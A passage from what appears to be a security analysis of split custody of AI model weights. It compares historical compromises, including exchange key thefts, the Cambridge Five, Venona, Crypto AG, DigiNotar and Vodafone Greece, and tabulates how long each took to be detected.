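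The Binance case is a weaker parallel to split custody than Bitfinex, because the signing service belonged to the same company as the wallets and nobody had presented it as an independent check. It still shows that ten years after the Bitfinex theft, a company with far more money to spend on security had not solved the problem of a signer that approves whatever requests it receives. Bitget, another exchange, may be a further recent example. Donnelly says it lost $387 million "the same way" in September 2026.

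The attackers have also become more selective. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) attributed 76 percent of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks between January and April to two North Korean operations. TRM Labs' analysts found that the main North Korean teams carry out a few carefully targeted attacks each year. A threshold may therefore have to hold against people who spend months studying one company, its staff and its suppliers.

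### A hundred signers at Chainflip

Multichain's nodes apparently had one operator, and two keys could open Bitfinex's wallets. Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, was supposed to be much harder to defeat. It divided its signing key among 150 validators, required 100 of them to take part in each signature, and replaced the key every three days. A thief still took about $12 million with a valid signature, as White reported in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*.

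The more plausible explanations are a flaw in the software that all the validators ran or an error in how they created or used the key. It is hard to believe that someone broke into 100 separately run computers within three days. One person might also have secretly run many of the validators, although controlling 100 would have been difficult. Chainflip said it had "identified the mechanism of key exposure" and blocked it, but it had not published an explanation.

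## One espionage service inside several institutions

The thieves at Bybit and Binance used altered software and stolen credentials, so they didn't need to recruit anyone. Soviet intelligence worked more slowly in the 1930s and 1940s, recruiting people one at a time until it had informants in separate British and American institutions, some of which existed to catch spies in the others. The informants had little need to work together, since whatever they took went to the same service.

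The British group is known as the Cambridge Five because all five men studied at the University of Cambridge. In January 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, released more than 100 old files, including 65 on three of the men: Kim Philby, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. Dunton's *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* describes the release and calls "spy ring" a misnomer, because the men knew and sometimes helped each other but mostly operated separately.

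### Five careers in the British state

*How a poorly drafted telegram spelled the decline and fall* (Burnett, 2021) lists the organisations each man served, and many of the dates come from the MI5 files. SIS, also called MI6, is the foreign intelligence service. SOE organised wartime sabotage abroad.

| Member | Where he worked |
|---|---|
| Donald Maclean | Foreign Office, 1935–51, with posts in Paris, Washington and Egypt |
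| Kim Philby | SOE, from 1940; SIS, from 1940 or 1941 until 1951 |
| Anthony Blunt | MI5, 1940–45 |
| Guy Burgess | SIS and SOE, around 1939–40; MI5, during the war; Foreign Office, 1944–51 |
| John Cairncross | Foreign Office, 1936–38; Treasury, 1938–40 and again from 1945; a minister's private office, 1940–42; the codebreaking service at Bletchley Park, 1942–43; SIS, 1943–45; Ministry of Supply, after 1948 |

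The National Archives (2025) says Philby joined SIS in 1940, while coldspur's blog post *Dick White's Devilish Plot* says 1941. Both may be right, because the SIS section that first hired him soon became part of SOE.

In early 1943 the Soviet service had Blunt in MI5, Philby in SIS, Maclean in the Foreign Office and Cairncross among the codebreakers. Dunton writes that by the early 1950s the group had penetrated all the major institutions of British state security, but this includes institutions its members had already left. Cairncross left the codebreakers in 1943 and Blunt left MI5 in 1945, and no other member of the group replaced them.

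An informant can copy an institution's secrets without controlling it, and one in the right job can also disable a check on other spies. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey, offered to defect to Britain. According to ABC News' *Queen Elizabeth II wasn't told about Soviet spy in her palace*, he had details of Soviet spies inside British intelligence, including Philby. Philby by then ran the SIS section dealing with Soviet intelligence. He warned the Russians, who abducted and executed Volkov. The new files contain Philby's 1963 admission of this to an SIS officer in Beirut.

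Some of the confessions in the files are unreliable. Philby said he had stopped spying in 1946, although he helped Maclean escape in 1951. Blunt denied any part in arranging that escape, but The National Archives' *Anthony Blunt's confession* says he assisted. The coldspur blog post *To Be Perfectly Blunt* argues that MI5 already had Blunt's confession in December 1963 and only pretended to obtain it in April 1964. Arthur Martin, the MI5 officer who questioned both Blunt and Cairncross, thought Blunt was holding something back but believed Cairncross, whom he considered a bad liar.

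### One recruiting ground

Arnold Deutsch, a Soviet intelligence officer, recruited Philby in 1934, and the group then grew largely through acquaintance. Burgess introduced Blunt to his first Soviet controller in 1937. Blunt recruited an American student, Michael Straight. Markson (2025), in *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years*, reports that Cairncross was recruited in 1936 by James Klugmann, a left-winger he had met at Cambridge. Cairncross had just joined the Foreign Office.

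Most of these men had no secrets to pass on when Soviet intelligence approached them, so nobody had much reason to watch them. Cambridge graduates also went on to jobs all over the government, so a recruiter who won over several able students there could expect them to end up in different departments, without having to infiltrate each one separately.

The departments might still have caught them before hiring them, but much of the vetting relied on personal acquaintance. Philby got into SOE, where Burgess already worked, because a fellow journalist mentioned his name to someone there. When he moved to SIS, its deputy head, Valentine Vivian, knew that he had been a Communist sympathiser as a student. Vivian asked Philby's father, an old acquaintance from Cambridge, who assured him that it had been youthful folly. Britain interned the father for a time during the war. These details come from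 a New York Review of Books review of three books on the group. The books rely partly on retired Soviet officers and their files.

The same review has an example of personal references working. Before the war, Philby wanted to join the Foreign Office, but his old teachers at Trinity College refused to recommend him because they thought him too left-wing for government service. That kept him out of the Foreign Office, but he still got into SIS, where the deputy head asked a more favourable referee. When two institutions vet people separately, a rejection by one can protect the other only if the other learns of it.

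Cairncross's superiors at the Foreign Office called his work "slipshod, inaccurate and untidy". But their complaint was about his competence, and he went on to the Treasury and then to more secret work.

### Philby as a go-between in Washington

In 1949 SIS sent Philby to Washington as its liaison officer with both the CIA and the FBI. A press report on his memoirs, kept in the CIA's files, says he had lunch once a week with James Angleton, one of his main contacts at the agency. He also coordinated the British and American halves of a plan to send guerrillas into Albania, according to another article in those files.

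Philby's most damaging access was to Venona, a secret American programme that partly deciphered Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s. NSA's *Venona Story*, an official history, says that he regularly received summaries of the decrypts and occasionally visited the codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia. He was seeing these results before the Americans officially briefed the CIA, their own foreign intelligence service, on Venona in 1953. According to coldspur, Philby's orders were to help the FBI trace the spies mentioned in the cables but not to help the CIA.

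One of those results was that someone in the British embassy in Washington had been leaking telegrams to the Russians in 1945. Philby was one of the few officials who knew of the search for the leaker, who turned out to be Maclean. Burnett found that Philby was advising the investigators within a month of arriving, and that he questioned their focus on junior staff and known Communists. The advice was sound and pointed towards diplomats like Maclean. Philby may have given it to look helpful, but the files Burnett quotes do not record his motive.

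The Soviet service also had an informant at Arlington Hall, a Russian speaker named Bill Weisband. He and Philby could report on the codebreakers' progress, but Moscow could not get back the cables the Americans had already collected.

Britain and the United States kept their agencies separate, but they needed someone to pass information between them, and that person could betray several agencies at once. Custodians who each held one share of a model would probably need a similar contact to investigate a leak involving more than one of them. The contact could be a weak point without holding a share, as Safe was in the Bybit theft.

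### Elizabeth Bentley's informants

Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI in late 1945 and described Soviet informants in the State and Treasury departments, the Pentagon, the White House and the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) names three of the senior officials she accused: Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt; Duncan Lee of the OSS; and Harry Dexter White, an assistant secretary of the Treasury.

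One of Bentley's main groups centred on Greg Silvermaster, a government economist. He and his wife, Helen, shared a house with Lud Ullman, who worked at the Treasury and later at the Pentagon. In one cable, the Soviet office in New York told Moscow it had 56 rolls of film from Silvermaster. Bentley also named a group around Victor Perlo, an economist at the War Production Board.

Soviet intelligence recruited its American informants from the American Communist Party. At its prewar peak the party had between 50,000 and 75,000 members, some in government jobs, and trusted members passed on information that probably reached Soviet intelligence. During the war the service that later became the KGB took over many of these informants, including some who had worked for Soviet military intelligence. It tried to manage them more professionally, but Bentley and others had already learned far more than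 they needed to about the rest of the network. The Cambridge spies were less vulnerable to a single defector.

The American agencies meanwhile kept useful warnings from each other. In August 1943 the FBI received an anonymous letter, typed on a Russian typewriter, that named 11 Soviet intelligence officers in North America. The FBI soon concluded that the letter was largely accurate but apparently did not show it to other agencies until after the war. The OSS's counterintelligence branch was not allowed to investigate Soviet intelligence and had little say over who got a security clearance. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover allegedly learned of the atomic bomb project only because his agents were watching a Communist official.

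Benson and Warner call wartime security "porous for Soviet agents and yet opaque for American counterintelligence agencies". Several agencies could each see part of the problem, but nobody outside the president's office put the parts together.

### Names in the Venona cables

The cables referred to informants by cover names, which the FBI tried to match to real people by comparing details in the messages with its own files. In 1948 it identified ROBERT, DORA and PILOT as Greg Silvermaster, Helen Silvermaster and Ullman. By then it had known Bentley's story for three years, so the matching was not entirely independent of her. But Soviet officers had written the cables before she talked to the FBI, and could not have adjusted them to fit her account. The identification of the Silvermaster household is therefore strong, and the NSA history says the cables confirmed much of what Bentley said.

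White's case is more disputed. The NSA lists him among the major agents that Venona exposed. He denied the accusation before Congress in August 1948 and died a few days later, and some historians argue that he was talking to Soviet officials as part of his job. The cables are evidence against him, but a Soviet officer's report that someone was a source does not prove what that person thought he was doing. Analysts also matched cover names in the cables to Currie and Lee. Both men denied spying, and historians still disagree about Currie.

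Some identifications were wrong. A footnote to one cable identified BUMBLE-BEE as David Greenglass, a spy in the atomic bomb project, until someone corrected it by hand to the journalist Walter Lippmann. The KGB sometimes used the same cover name for different people. Benson and Phillips (1995) warned that some people mentioned in their internal NSA history might have been cooperating with the FBI or an allied service.

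The absence of a name from the decrypted cables also proves little, because the codebreakers could read 49 percent of the KGB cables sent from New York to Moscow in 1944 but only 1.5 percent of those sent from Washington in 1945.

### Three spies at Los Alamos

Soviet intelligence had at least four informants at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb. Benson and Warner could put names to three of them:

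- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team. The Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable.
- Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was still a teenager when he offered his help to the Russians.
- David Greenglass, an army machinist whom Julius Rosenberg, his brother-in-law, brought in.

None of the three appears to have known at the time that the others were spying. Their material overlapped, most importantly on implosion, a method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with shaped explosives. Fuchs and Hall both described the method, and Greenglass sketched moulds for the explosives. Couriers took the reports to the Soviet consulate in New York, where Leonid Kvasnikov, an engineer, ran the office that coordinated the atomic spies and sent their information to Moscow.

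Overlapping reports are valuable because any one source may be mistaken or lying. Suppose each source has a one in five chance of passing on a false figure, and a false figure is equally likely to be any of ten wrong values. A single report is then right 80 percent of the time. Two independent reports are both right 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and give the same false figure only 0.4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1). So if two reports match, they are right about 99 percent of the time (64 / 64.4).

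One source's report can confirm another's only if the sources are independent. If American counterintelligence had been feeding both sources the same false figure, their reports would have matched anyway, and the second would have added nothing. A spy service therefore wants independent sources for much the same reason that the owner of a split secret wants independent holders.

Moscow did keep track of which information was new. In April 1945 it told New York that a report from Fuchs was of great value and contained "information received for the first time from you" about one method of separating uranium. This suggests that analysts compared reports as they came in, though it does not show that they checked Fuchs's reports against Hall's.

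Los Alamos is a poor model of a threshold scheme because it was a single laboratory, and any one of the three spies could give away a secret without the others. But the spies had arrived by different routes and under different employers, and Kvasnikov's office could combine what they knew without introducing them to each other.

An outside service could collect shares of a model in the same way, from one employee at each custodian. The reward that Gong and colleagues proposed for betraying a conspiracy would do little to stop it. Claiming the reward requires knowing the whole secret, so an employee who had handed over one share could not claim it, and the service that had all the shares would rather keep quiet.

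Soviet intelligence did not keep its sources entirely separate. In June 1945 one courier, Harry Gold, collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass, so investigators who found Gold could trace both men.

### Suspicion in Moscow

The Cambridge group was so well placed that Moscow had trouble believing it was genuine. The New York Review of Books reports that headquarters decided in 1943 that Philby must be a British plant, because he had moved so easily from SOE into SIS. When he became head of the SIS section on Soviet intelligence, Moscow asked him for a list of British spies in Russia. He answered that there were none, and headquarters took this as proof that he was lying.

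By 1944 headquarters was convinced that the whole group was working on British instructions. It reasoned that no competent service would give secret work to men with known Communist pasts. An analyst named Elena Modrzhinskaya compiled a dossier that supposedly proved it. If she had been right, agreement between Philby's reports and Blunt's would have meant nothing, because the same British officials would have directed both. Before Moscow cleared the group, it made Philby write out his life story repeatedly so that it could look for contradictions.

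This account is second-hand, and the retired officers behind it had an incentive to embellish. If it is roughly right, controlling several institutions can be less useful to an actor than it looks, because the actor may not trust what it receives. That distrust would matter less to someone stealing a model, who could check the stolen material by rebuilding the weights and trying to run the model.

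The service also had limited influence over where its people worked. Cairncross told MI5 that his move to the Treasury in 1938 was a relief because he no longer saw interesting papers. At Bletchley Park he summarised decrypted German messages. His controller was enthusiastic for the first time and paid him £100 for information about a German attack. His next move, to SIS, displeased the controller, who showed little interest in his work there. After the war he went back to the Treasury, where most of what he handled was unclassified. He tried to leave the civil service in 1948, partly to get away from the Russians. He also said he never knew Maclean or Philby was a spy.

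Restricting information inside the government had some effect even on Philby. In May 1951 British officials in London were preparing to question Maclean but sent their staff in Washington only partial updates. On 16 May Philby concluded from a badly worded telegram that the interview would take place soon after the 23rd. Soviet officers in London expected it on 28 May and arranged for Maclean to leave before then. The British actually planned to question him between 18 and 25 June. MI5 sent the correct timing to Washington on 25 May, too late for Philby to pass it on, and Maclean fled that night. Burgess, who had lived in Philby's house in Washington, went with him, and the British soon recalled Philby to London as a suspect.

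## How the compromises came to light, and after how long

By May 1951 MI5 knew enough about Donald Maclean to plan his questioning. Newspapers reported his disappearance in June, but the British government did not publicly confirm that he had been a Soviet spy until September 1955. He had joined the Foreign Office in 1935, so his detection lag was 16 years measured to MI5's discovery and 20 years measured to the public confirmation. For Crypto AG, the two measures differ by more than 40 years.

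Each case therefore needs four dates:

- **Start:** when the covert control began, or when a spy entered the institution.
- **First private knowledge:** when someone outside the operation first knew of it or had serious grounds to suspect it. This includes deceived employees of the compromised party.
- **First public suspicion:** when someone first voiced the suspicion openly.
- **Public proof:** when documents, a confession, an official finding or data that anyone can check became public.

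### Hans Bühler and the warnings about Crypto AG

Peter Frutiger, Crypto AG's dismissed head of research, took his accusations to the Swiss police in 1977, without result. Hints also reached the public through William Friedman's papers, which contained incriminating correspondence with Hagelin, and through James Bamford's 1982 book *The Puzzle Palace*, which described the two men's dealings. President Reagan's careless remarks alerted some of the countries under surveillance, according to a Washington Post passage reprinted by DV Hardware.

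The biggest threat to the operation began when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, who had flown to Tehran on 14 March 1992. At the end of the month the Swiss embassy told the company that Iran was holding him for spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol. Miller's Washington Post article says that Iran was acting on old suspicions about the machines, but Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* reports that the Iranians never mentioned rigged equipment. The CIA concluded that Iran had probably seized Bühler to bargain for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested over the murder of a former Iranian prime minister. Iran soon resumed buying from the company, which fits the CIA's explanation better.

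Bühler knew nothing about the CIA or the weakened algorithms. His captors interrogated him three times a day for nine months. The BND secretly paid his $1 million bail after the White House refused to let the CIA contribute half, and he returned in January 1993, traumatised and suspicious of his employer. A journalist slipped a phone number into his pocket at Zurich airport. Crypto AG's chief executive fired him in March, although the secret owners would have preferred to keep him close. A week later Bühler called the number and reached Frutiger.

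On 23 March 1994 Swiss and Austrian television broadcast their accusations, with Frutiger shown only as a silhouette. By then Bühler was claiming, correctly, that the BND was behind the company. The chief executive, Michael Grupe, knew the charges were true but denied them on the programme. He argued that the Swiss and German governments bought from Crypto AG and would hardly do so if its machines were rigged. The CIA history says his performance "may have saved the program".

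The accusers were flawed witnesses. A book by the Swiss journalist Res Strehle, published to coincide with the broadcast, also raised unsupported suspicions about the death of the founder's son, which made the other allegations easier to dismiss. Frutiger lost his nerve under police questioning and denied that the silhouette was his. Another engineer, who had worked at the company for 27 years, said he had proof that one machine was rigged but could not produce it because of a confidentiality agreement. A Swiss military intelligence official had also told the CIA that he could make sure any official investigation found no manipulation.

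Crypto AG also took Bühler to court. In 1995 he broke a restraining order by giving an interview to Scott Shane of the Baltimore Sun, which weakened his position. He settled, declared his accusations groundless and agreed to pay 100,000 francs each time he spoke to the press again.

Shane kept questioning other employees. On 10 December 1995 the Sun reported on the minutes of a 1975 meeting about the company's machines. The minutes listed Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptographer, under her own name as a consultant from Intercom Associates, the CIA's front company. This was documentary evidence that the NSA had helped with the designs, though not that the CIA owned the manufacturer.

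Crypto AG replied within days. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a post on a cryptography mailing list, quotes a statement in which the company called the story "pure invention" and said such tales went back "25 or more years". The secret purchase took place in 1970, 25 years before the statement.

The following year, Der Spiegel (1996) quoted a former employee who said that the German cipher office had prescribed the company's methods. Crypto Museum says he was probably Frutiger under a false name, so a reader who counted him as a new witness would have overestimated how many people supported the accusation.

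### Why customers kept buying

Crypto AG did lose some business because of the publicity. Miller reports that at least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts, among them Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. But most of the evidence concerned designs from the 1970s, and a government that believed the evidence still had to find a better alternative.

Few customers had the specialists to design their own machines or test someone else's. Iraq had the means, and largely left the market because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production. Others had to choose a foreign supplier, and intelligence services also influenced several of Crypto AG's Western competitors. Politics narrowed the choice further. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the former Eastern Bloc countries no longer wanted Soviet machines and became potential customers of Crypto AG.

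The company's repairs also reassured customers who complained. Around 2000, another chief executive cited the company's impenetrable Liechtenstein holding as proof that no outsider could be involved.

Many governments, especially in poorer countries, never got round to replacing equipment that still worked. New orders for Swiss machines also continued. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland approved exports of encryption machines worth 19.5 million francs to Bahrain after the protests there in 2011, and 16.6 million francs' worth to Jordan in 2013. Some of this equipment may not have come from Crypto AG.

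Journalists in Germany, Switzerland and the United States published the proof of ownership on 11 February 2020, after more than two years of work on the leaked histories. Crypto AG had sold most of its business in 2018 and gone into liquidation in 2019, so the leak came too late to protect its customers. Schneier (2020) commented in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the rigging "isn't really news" and that only the documents were new.

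That was true for specialists, but the documents, unlike the rumours, led to a Swiss parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry found more files in a Cold War bunker after officials had thought all the evidence was destroyed. Those files confirmed that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

### DigiNotar's forty days of silence

DigiNotar had an automatic daily test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records. The test was not working when the intruder produced the first rogue certificates on 10 July 2011. Staff got it running again on 19 July, and it immediately showed a mismatch. The intrusion had begun on 17 June, so the company detected it after 32 days.

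Hoogstraaten and colleagues reconstructed what DigiNotar did next:

1. It formed a response team and revoked the rogue certificates it had found. On 20 July it discovered more, along with the intruder's message.
2. It consulted an outside security firm on 25 July. Two days later the firm reported that the intruder had compromised a web server and a certificate server.
3. On 28 July it learned that someone at an Iranian internet address had checked whether one of the rogue certificates was valid.

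DigiNotar's staff believed they had contained the incident, and the company did not make it public. The large-scale interception of Iranian users' Gmail traffic followed in August. DigiNotar could not have revoked the Google certificate individually, because its records did not contain it. But if it had told the browser makers everything it knew, they could have stopped accepting any of its certificates, as they did in September, and that might have prevented most of the damage.

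The public warning came on 28 August, when a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had refused to open Gmail because of an invalid certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites, and this certificate's key was not on it. The Dutch government's computer emergency team heard about the problem from its German counterpart and contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that day. It reported the break-in to the police on 5 September, 48 days after its own test had found it.

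### The undelivered text messages in Athens

The compromise of Vodafone Greece came to light because the intruders made a mistake on 24 January 2005 while trying to update their software on one exchange. Text messages from another carrier stopped arriving, and the exchange produced a series of error messages. Vodafone's technicians could not find the cause and sent a copy of the exchange's memory to Ericsson, according to BadCyber.

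Ericsson studied the copies away from the exchange, where the intruders' software could not hide itself. The analysts found a list of phone numbers and then a program that nobody at Ericsson or Vodafone had authorised. They told Vodafone on 4 March, seven months after the intruders first installed their software. Rhysider says on his podcast Darknet Diaries that Ericsson's Greek contractor Intracom reconstructed the program's code. If he is right, Ericsson relied for part of its analysis on a company that later came under suspicion.

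Vodafone's technicians isolated the program within a few days, and the chief executive ordered them to remove it. BadCyber dates the order to 8 March and Rhysider to the 9th. (They also disagree on whether the list contained 103 or 106 numbers.) Investigators would normally have copied all the evidence first and tried to trace the 14 phones receiving the calls. A phone can be located to within a few feet, but only while it is switched on. BadCyber says the tapping continued until the removal, and the users then switched off all 14 phones. If the last calls were instead on 4 March, the users may already have been warned, and the removal did less harm to the investigation.

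Other evidence disappeared for more ordinary reasons. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days because they lacked disk space. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded the servers that controlled access to the exchanges, which erased old records that had no backups. Vodafone then destroyed its visitor books after the usual six months.

The prime minister learned of the tapping on 10 March 2005, but the public did not find out until the end of January 2006, when the newspaper *Ta Nea* published material from the investigation. The government confirmed the tapping a few days later. The authorities eventually fined Vodafone €76 million for obstructing the investigation.

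### Juniper's own review

Juniper found the altered constant during an internal review of its source code in late 2015, about 40 months after the first affected release. It is unclear what prompted the review. The company announced the VPN flaw on 17 December but did not explain how it worked. Outside researchers compared the repaired software with earlier releases and identified the changed constant within days.

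If Juniper had checked the code before reassuring customers about *Q* in October 2013, it would have found the change about two years sooner.

### Soviet mistakes, defectors and confessions

Venona was possible because a factory mistakenly printed thousands of one-time pad sheets twice in 1942. Soviet intelligence encrypted its cables with these sheets of random numbers, and the encryption is unbreakable if each sheet is used only once. Two messages encrypted with the same sheet gave American codebreakers the same kind of weakness to exploit as the repeating stream of a weak Crypto AG machine.

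Investigators used the decrypted cables to identify Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who had both spied at Los Alamos, within about a year of each other. Fuchs confessed to British investigators in January 1950 and was convicted in March. Hall admitted nothing, and the FBI could not use the cables against him in court without revealing that the Americans had read them, so he was never charged. The public learned about Hall 45 years later than about Fuchs, after the NSA released the first Venona cables in 1995.

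Defectors could expose a whole network at once. Elizabeth Bentley went to the FBI in late 1945 and testified publicly before Congress in 1948. Maclean and Guy Burgess had been missing for almost three years when Vladimir Petrov, a Soviet intelligence officer, defected in Australia in 1954. His information led the British government to publish an official account of the two men in 1955.

Philby had been a suspect since Burgess fled. A member of Parliament named him in October 1955, but the foreign secretary cleared him a few weeks later. Philby confessed to an SIS officer in January 1963, and the government confirmed in July that he had been a spy.

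The prospect of a background check helped to expose Blunt. In 1963 the White House offered a post on an arts council to Michael Straight, whom Blunt had recruited at Cambridge. Straight expected the FBI to look into his past, so he told the authorities about it himself and named Blunt. MI5 had Blunt's confession by April 1964 and granted him immunity. He remained the Queen's art adviser until he retired. Margaret Thatcher identified him to Parliament in November 1979.

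### The dates compared

"Alleged" marks cases in which covert control remains unproven. Chainflip is missing because nobody has established how its key was exposed.

| Case | Start | First private knowledge | First public suspicion | Public proof | Sources for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | June 1970 | 1977 | By 1982 | February 2020 | Crypto Museum; Bamford |
| Omnisec (alleged) | Unknown | 2002–08 | November 2020 | None of ownership | GPDel; SRF |
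| Dual EC standard (alleged) | Unknown, by 2005 | Early 2005 | 2007 | None; strong evidence in September 2013 | Project Bullrun; Shumow and Ferguson |
| WoSign and StartCom | November 2015 | By February 2016 | By September 2016 | September 2016 | Markham; Mozilla |
| TrustCor (alleged) | Unknown | Unknown | November 2022 | None | Mozilla |
| VPN families | Unknown | Unknown | By 2025 | 2025 | Mixon-Baca and colleagues |
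| Comodo | 15 March 2011 | Almost at once | March 2011 | March 2011 | Comodo; Mozilla |
| DigiNotar | 17 June 2011 | 19 July 2011 | 28 August 2011 | 5 September 2011 | Hoogstraaten and colleagues |
| Juniper | By August 2012 | Late 2015 | December 2015 | December 2015 | Checkoway and colleagues |
| Vodafone Greece | August 2004 | 4 March 2005 | January 2006 | February 2006 | BadCyber |
| Salt Typhoon | 2021 or earlier | Mid-2024 | Autumn 2024 | November 2024 | NSA, CISA and FBI |
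| Multichain | Unknown | Unknown | July 2023 | July 2023, on the company's word | The Block |
| Bitfinex | Unknown | August 2016 | August 2016 | August 2023 | OCCRP |
| Bybit | By 19 February 2025 | 21 February 2025 | 21 February 2025 | 26 February 2025 | The Block; DL News |
| Binance | September 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | Late 2026 | Greig |
| Maclean | 1935 | By May 1951 | June 1951 | September 1955 | Burnett; British government |
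| Philby | 1940 | 1951 | October 1955 | July 1963 | Statements in Parliament |
| Blunt | 1940 | 1963 | 1979 | November 1979 | The National Archives; Thatcher |
| Silvermaster group | Unknown | Late 1945 | 1948 | 1995 | Benson and Warner |
| Fuchs | 1944 | 1949 | February 1950 | March 1950 | Benson and Warner |
| Hall | 1944 | 1950 | 1995–96 | 1995–96 | Benson and Warner |

Fourteen cases have usable dates for when the compromise began, when someone outside the operation first knew, and when the public had proof. The median lag was about three years until an outsider knew and between three and four years until the public had proof. These figures are sensitive to which cases are included. Without the five Soviet spies, the median lag until an outsider knew falls to three or four months.

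The two medians are close together, but the gap between private knowledge and public proof exceeded ten years for Crypto AG, Philby, Blunt, Hall and the Silvermaster group. In all five cases, police or intelligence services knew first. The Americans kept quiet to protect Venona, MI5 had promised Blunt immunity, and Swiss intelligence was itself using Crypto AG's weaknesses. People who depend on a compromised party may therefore remain exposed long after someone else detects the compromise.

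### What set off each discovery

Some discoveries had several causes. This count takes the event that first put someone on the right track:

- **Attacker's error (5):** Vodafone Greece, Maclean, Philby, Fuchs and Hall.
- **A check outside the party's control (5):** WoSign and StartCom, TrustCor, the VPN families, Dual EC and, probably, Omnisec.
- **Visible loss (4):** Multichain, Bitfinex, Bybit and Binance.
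- **A leak or defector (3):** Crypto AG, the Silvermaster group and Blunt.
- **Internal review (3):** DigiNotar, Comodo and Juniper.
- **Unclear (1):** Salt Typhoon.

The four Soviet cases listed under attacker's error all result from the duplicated pads. Venona exposed Fuchs, Hall and Maclean, and Maclean's escape with Burgess drew attention to Philby. If these cases are counted as one mistake, outside checks are the most common trigger for discovery.

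Outside checks worked because the attacker could not alter the evidence. WoSign could not change the Hong Kong company register or the timestamps in public certificate logs. Chrome's list of Google keys was also out of the attacker's reach, unlike DigiNotar's status service, and it later led to the break-in becoming public. At Vodafone, the intruders' error raised the alarm, but Ericsson had to examine the memory on another machine to find the cause.

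The thefts of digital assets came to light fastest because the owners could see that their money was gone. Copying a secret leaves the original in place, so the victims rarely get such a warning.

None of the 21 discoveries came from a scheduled outside audit. WoSign's auditor missed thousands of faulty certificates, and the laboratory that certified ScreenOS did not notice that one of the software's two random number generators never ran. DigiNotar's daily test is the only scheduled check that clearly found a compromise, and it had not been working when the company most needed it. Comodo's internal check and Juniper's code review may also have been routine, but the companies' accounts are unclear on this. Straight's worry about a background check contributed to one more discovery, before anyone had carried out the check.

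### Spies, software flaws and network intrusions

Larger collections of cases give very different lags. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 Americans, about a quarter of whom were caught before they had passed on any secrets. The table has no such cases because it includes only spies who succeeded well enough to become famous. Some of the Americans also spied for many years. The navy's John Walker spied for about 17 years until his former wife reported him, and the FBI's Robert Hanssen spied on and off for more than 20 until his own agency bought a file on him from a former Russian intelligence officer.

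*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, provides the best-known figures on how long undisclosed software flaws stay secret. It examined 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws, and estimated that a flaw stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after it was first discovered. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. These figures cover flaws whether or not anyone used them, whereas the table shows how long actual compromises lasted. The study also predates the large-scale use of AI to search for flaws, so flaws probably stay secret for less time now.

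Intrusions into company networks are usually discovered much sooner. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the security company Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days from intrusion to discovery for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. This is partly because extortionists announce themselves. When the attacker told the victim, typically with a ransom note, the median was five days, compared with 26 when another outside party gave the warning. Mandiant also counts only the days until the victim finds out, even if the public never does. By that measure, DigiNotar's lag was 32 days and Vodafone's was seven months.

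Mandiant's 11-day median therefore mainly reflects ordinary intruders, many of whom want the victim to notice them eventually. Most of the actors in the table wanted lasting access and hid it carefully. The months it took to discover the compromise at Vodafone, and the years it took at Juniper, are a better guide than the median to how long a secretly controlled custodian might go undetected.

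## What a record of exposed cases can and cannot measure

All these detection lags come from compromises that somebody eventually exposed. If a spy service bought a supplier in 1995 and nobody has noticed, the purchase is missing from the record. Known cases also tend to be the ones dramatic enough for journalists, courts or parliaments to study closely. They are good evidence of how covert control works, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens or how long it usually lasts.

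### The compromises nobody has found

Known cases tend to understate how long compromises stay secret, especially recent ones, because those that stay hidden longest have not yet been counted. Suppose three compromises began in 2010 and take 5, 15 and 40 years to come to light. Someone who collects the known cases in 2026 finds only the first two and calculates an average lag of 10 years, although the true average is 20. An operation that began in 2000 and stays hidden for as long as the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG did will not become public until about 2050.

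The record also underrepresents short cases, because few people write books about a spy who was caught in the first week. But those missing cases mostly involve clumsy actors. For an actor who hides carefully, the missing long cases probably matter more.

Economists have the same difficulty with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices, because they see only the cartels that authorities have discovered. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Birth and Death of Cartels*, call this the fundamental obstacle to judging competition policy. If a policy deters some cartels and exposes more of the rest, the number of discovered cartels can rise while the total falls. Likewise, the run of certificate authority scandals after 2011 may partly reflect better checks, such as Google's public certificate logs, rather than more misconduct.

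A cartel can break up without ever being discovered, just as a secret owner can sell a company without being exposed. To work out which way the durations of discovered cartels are biased, Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, modelled how cartels form, end and get discovered. Nobody seems to have built such a model for compromised security parties, so the size of the bias is unknown.

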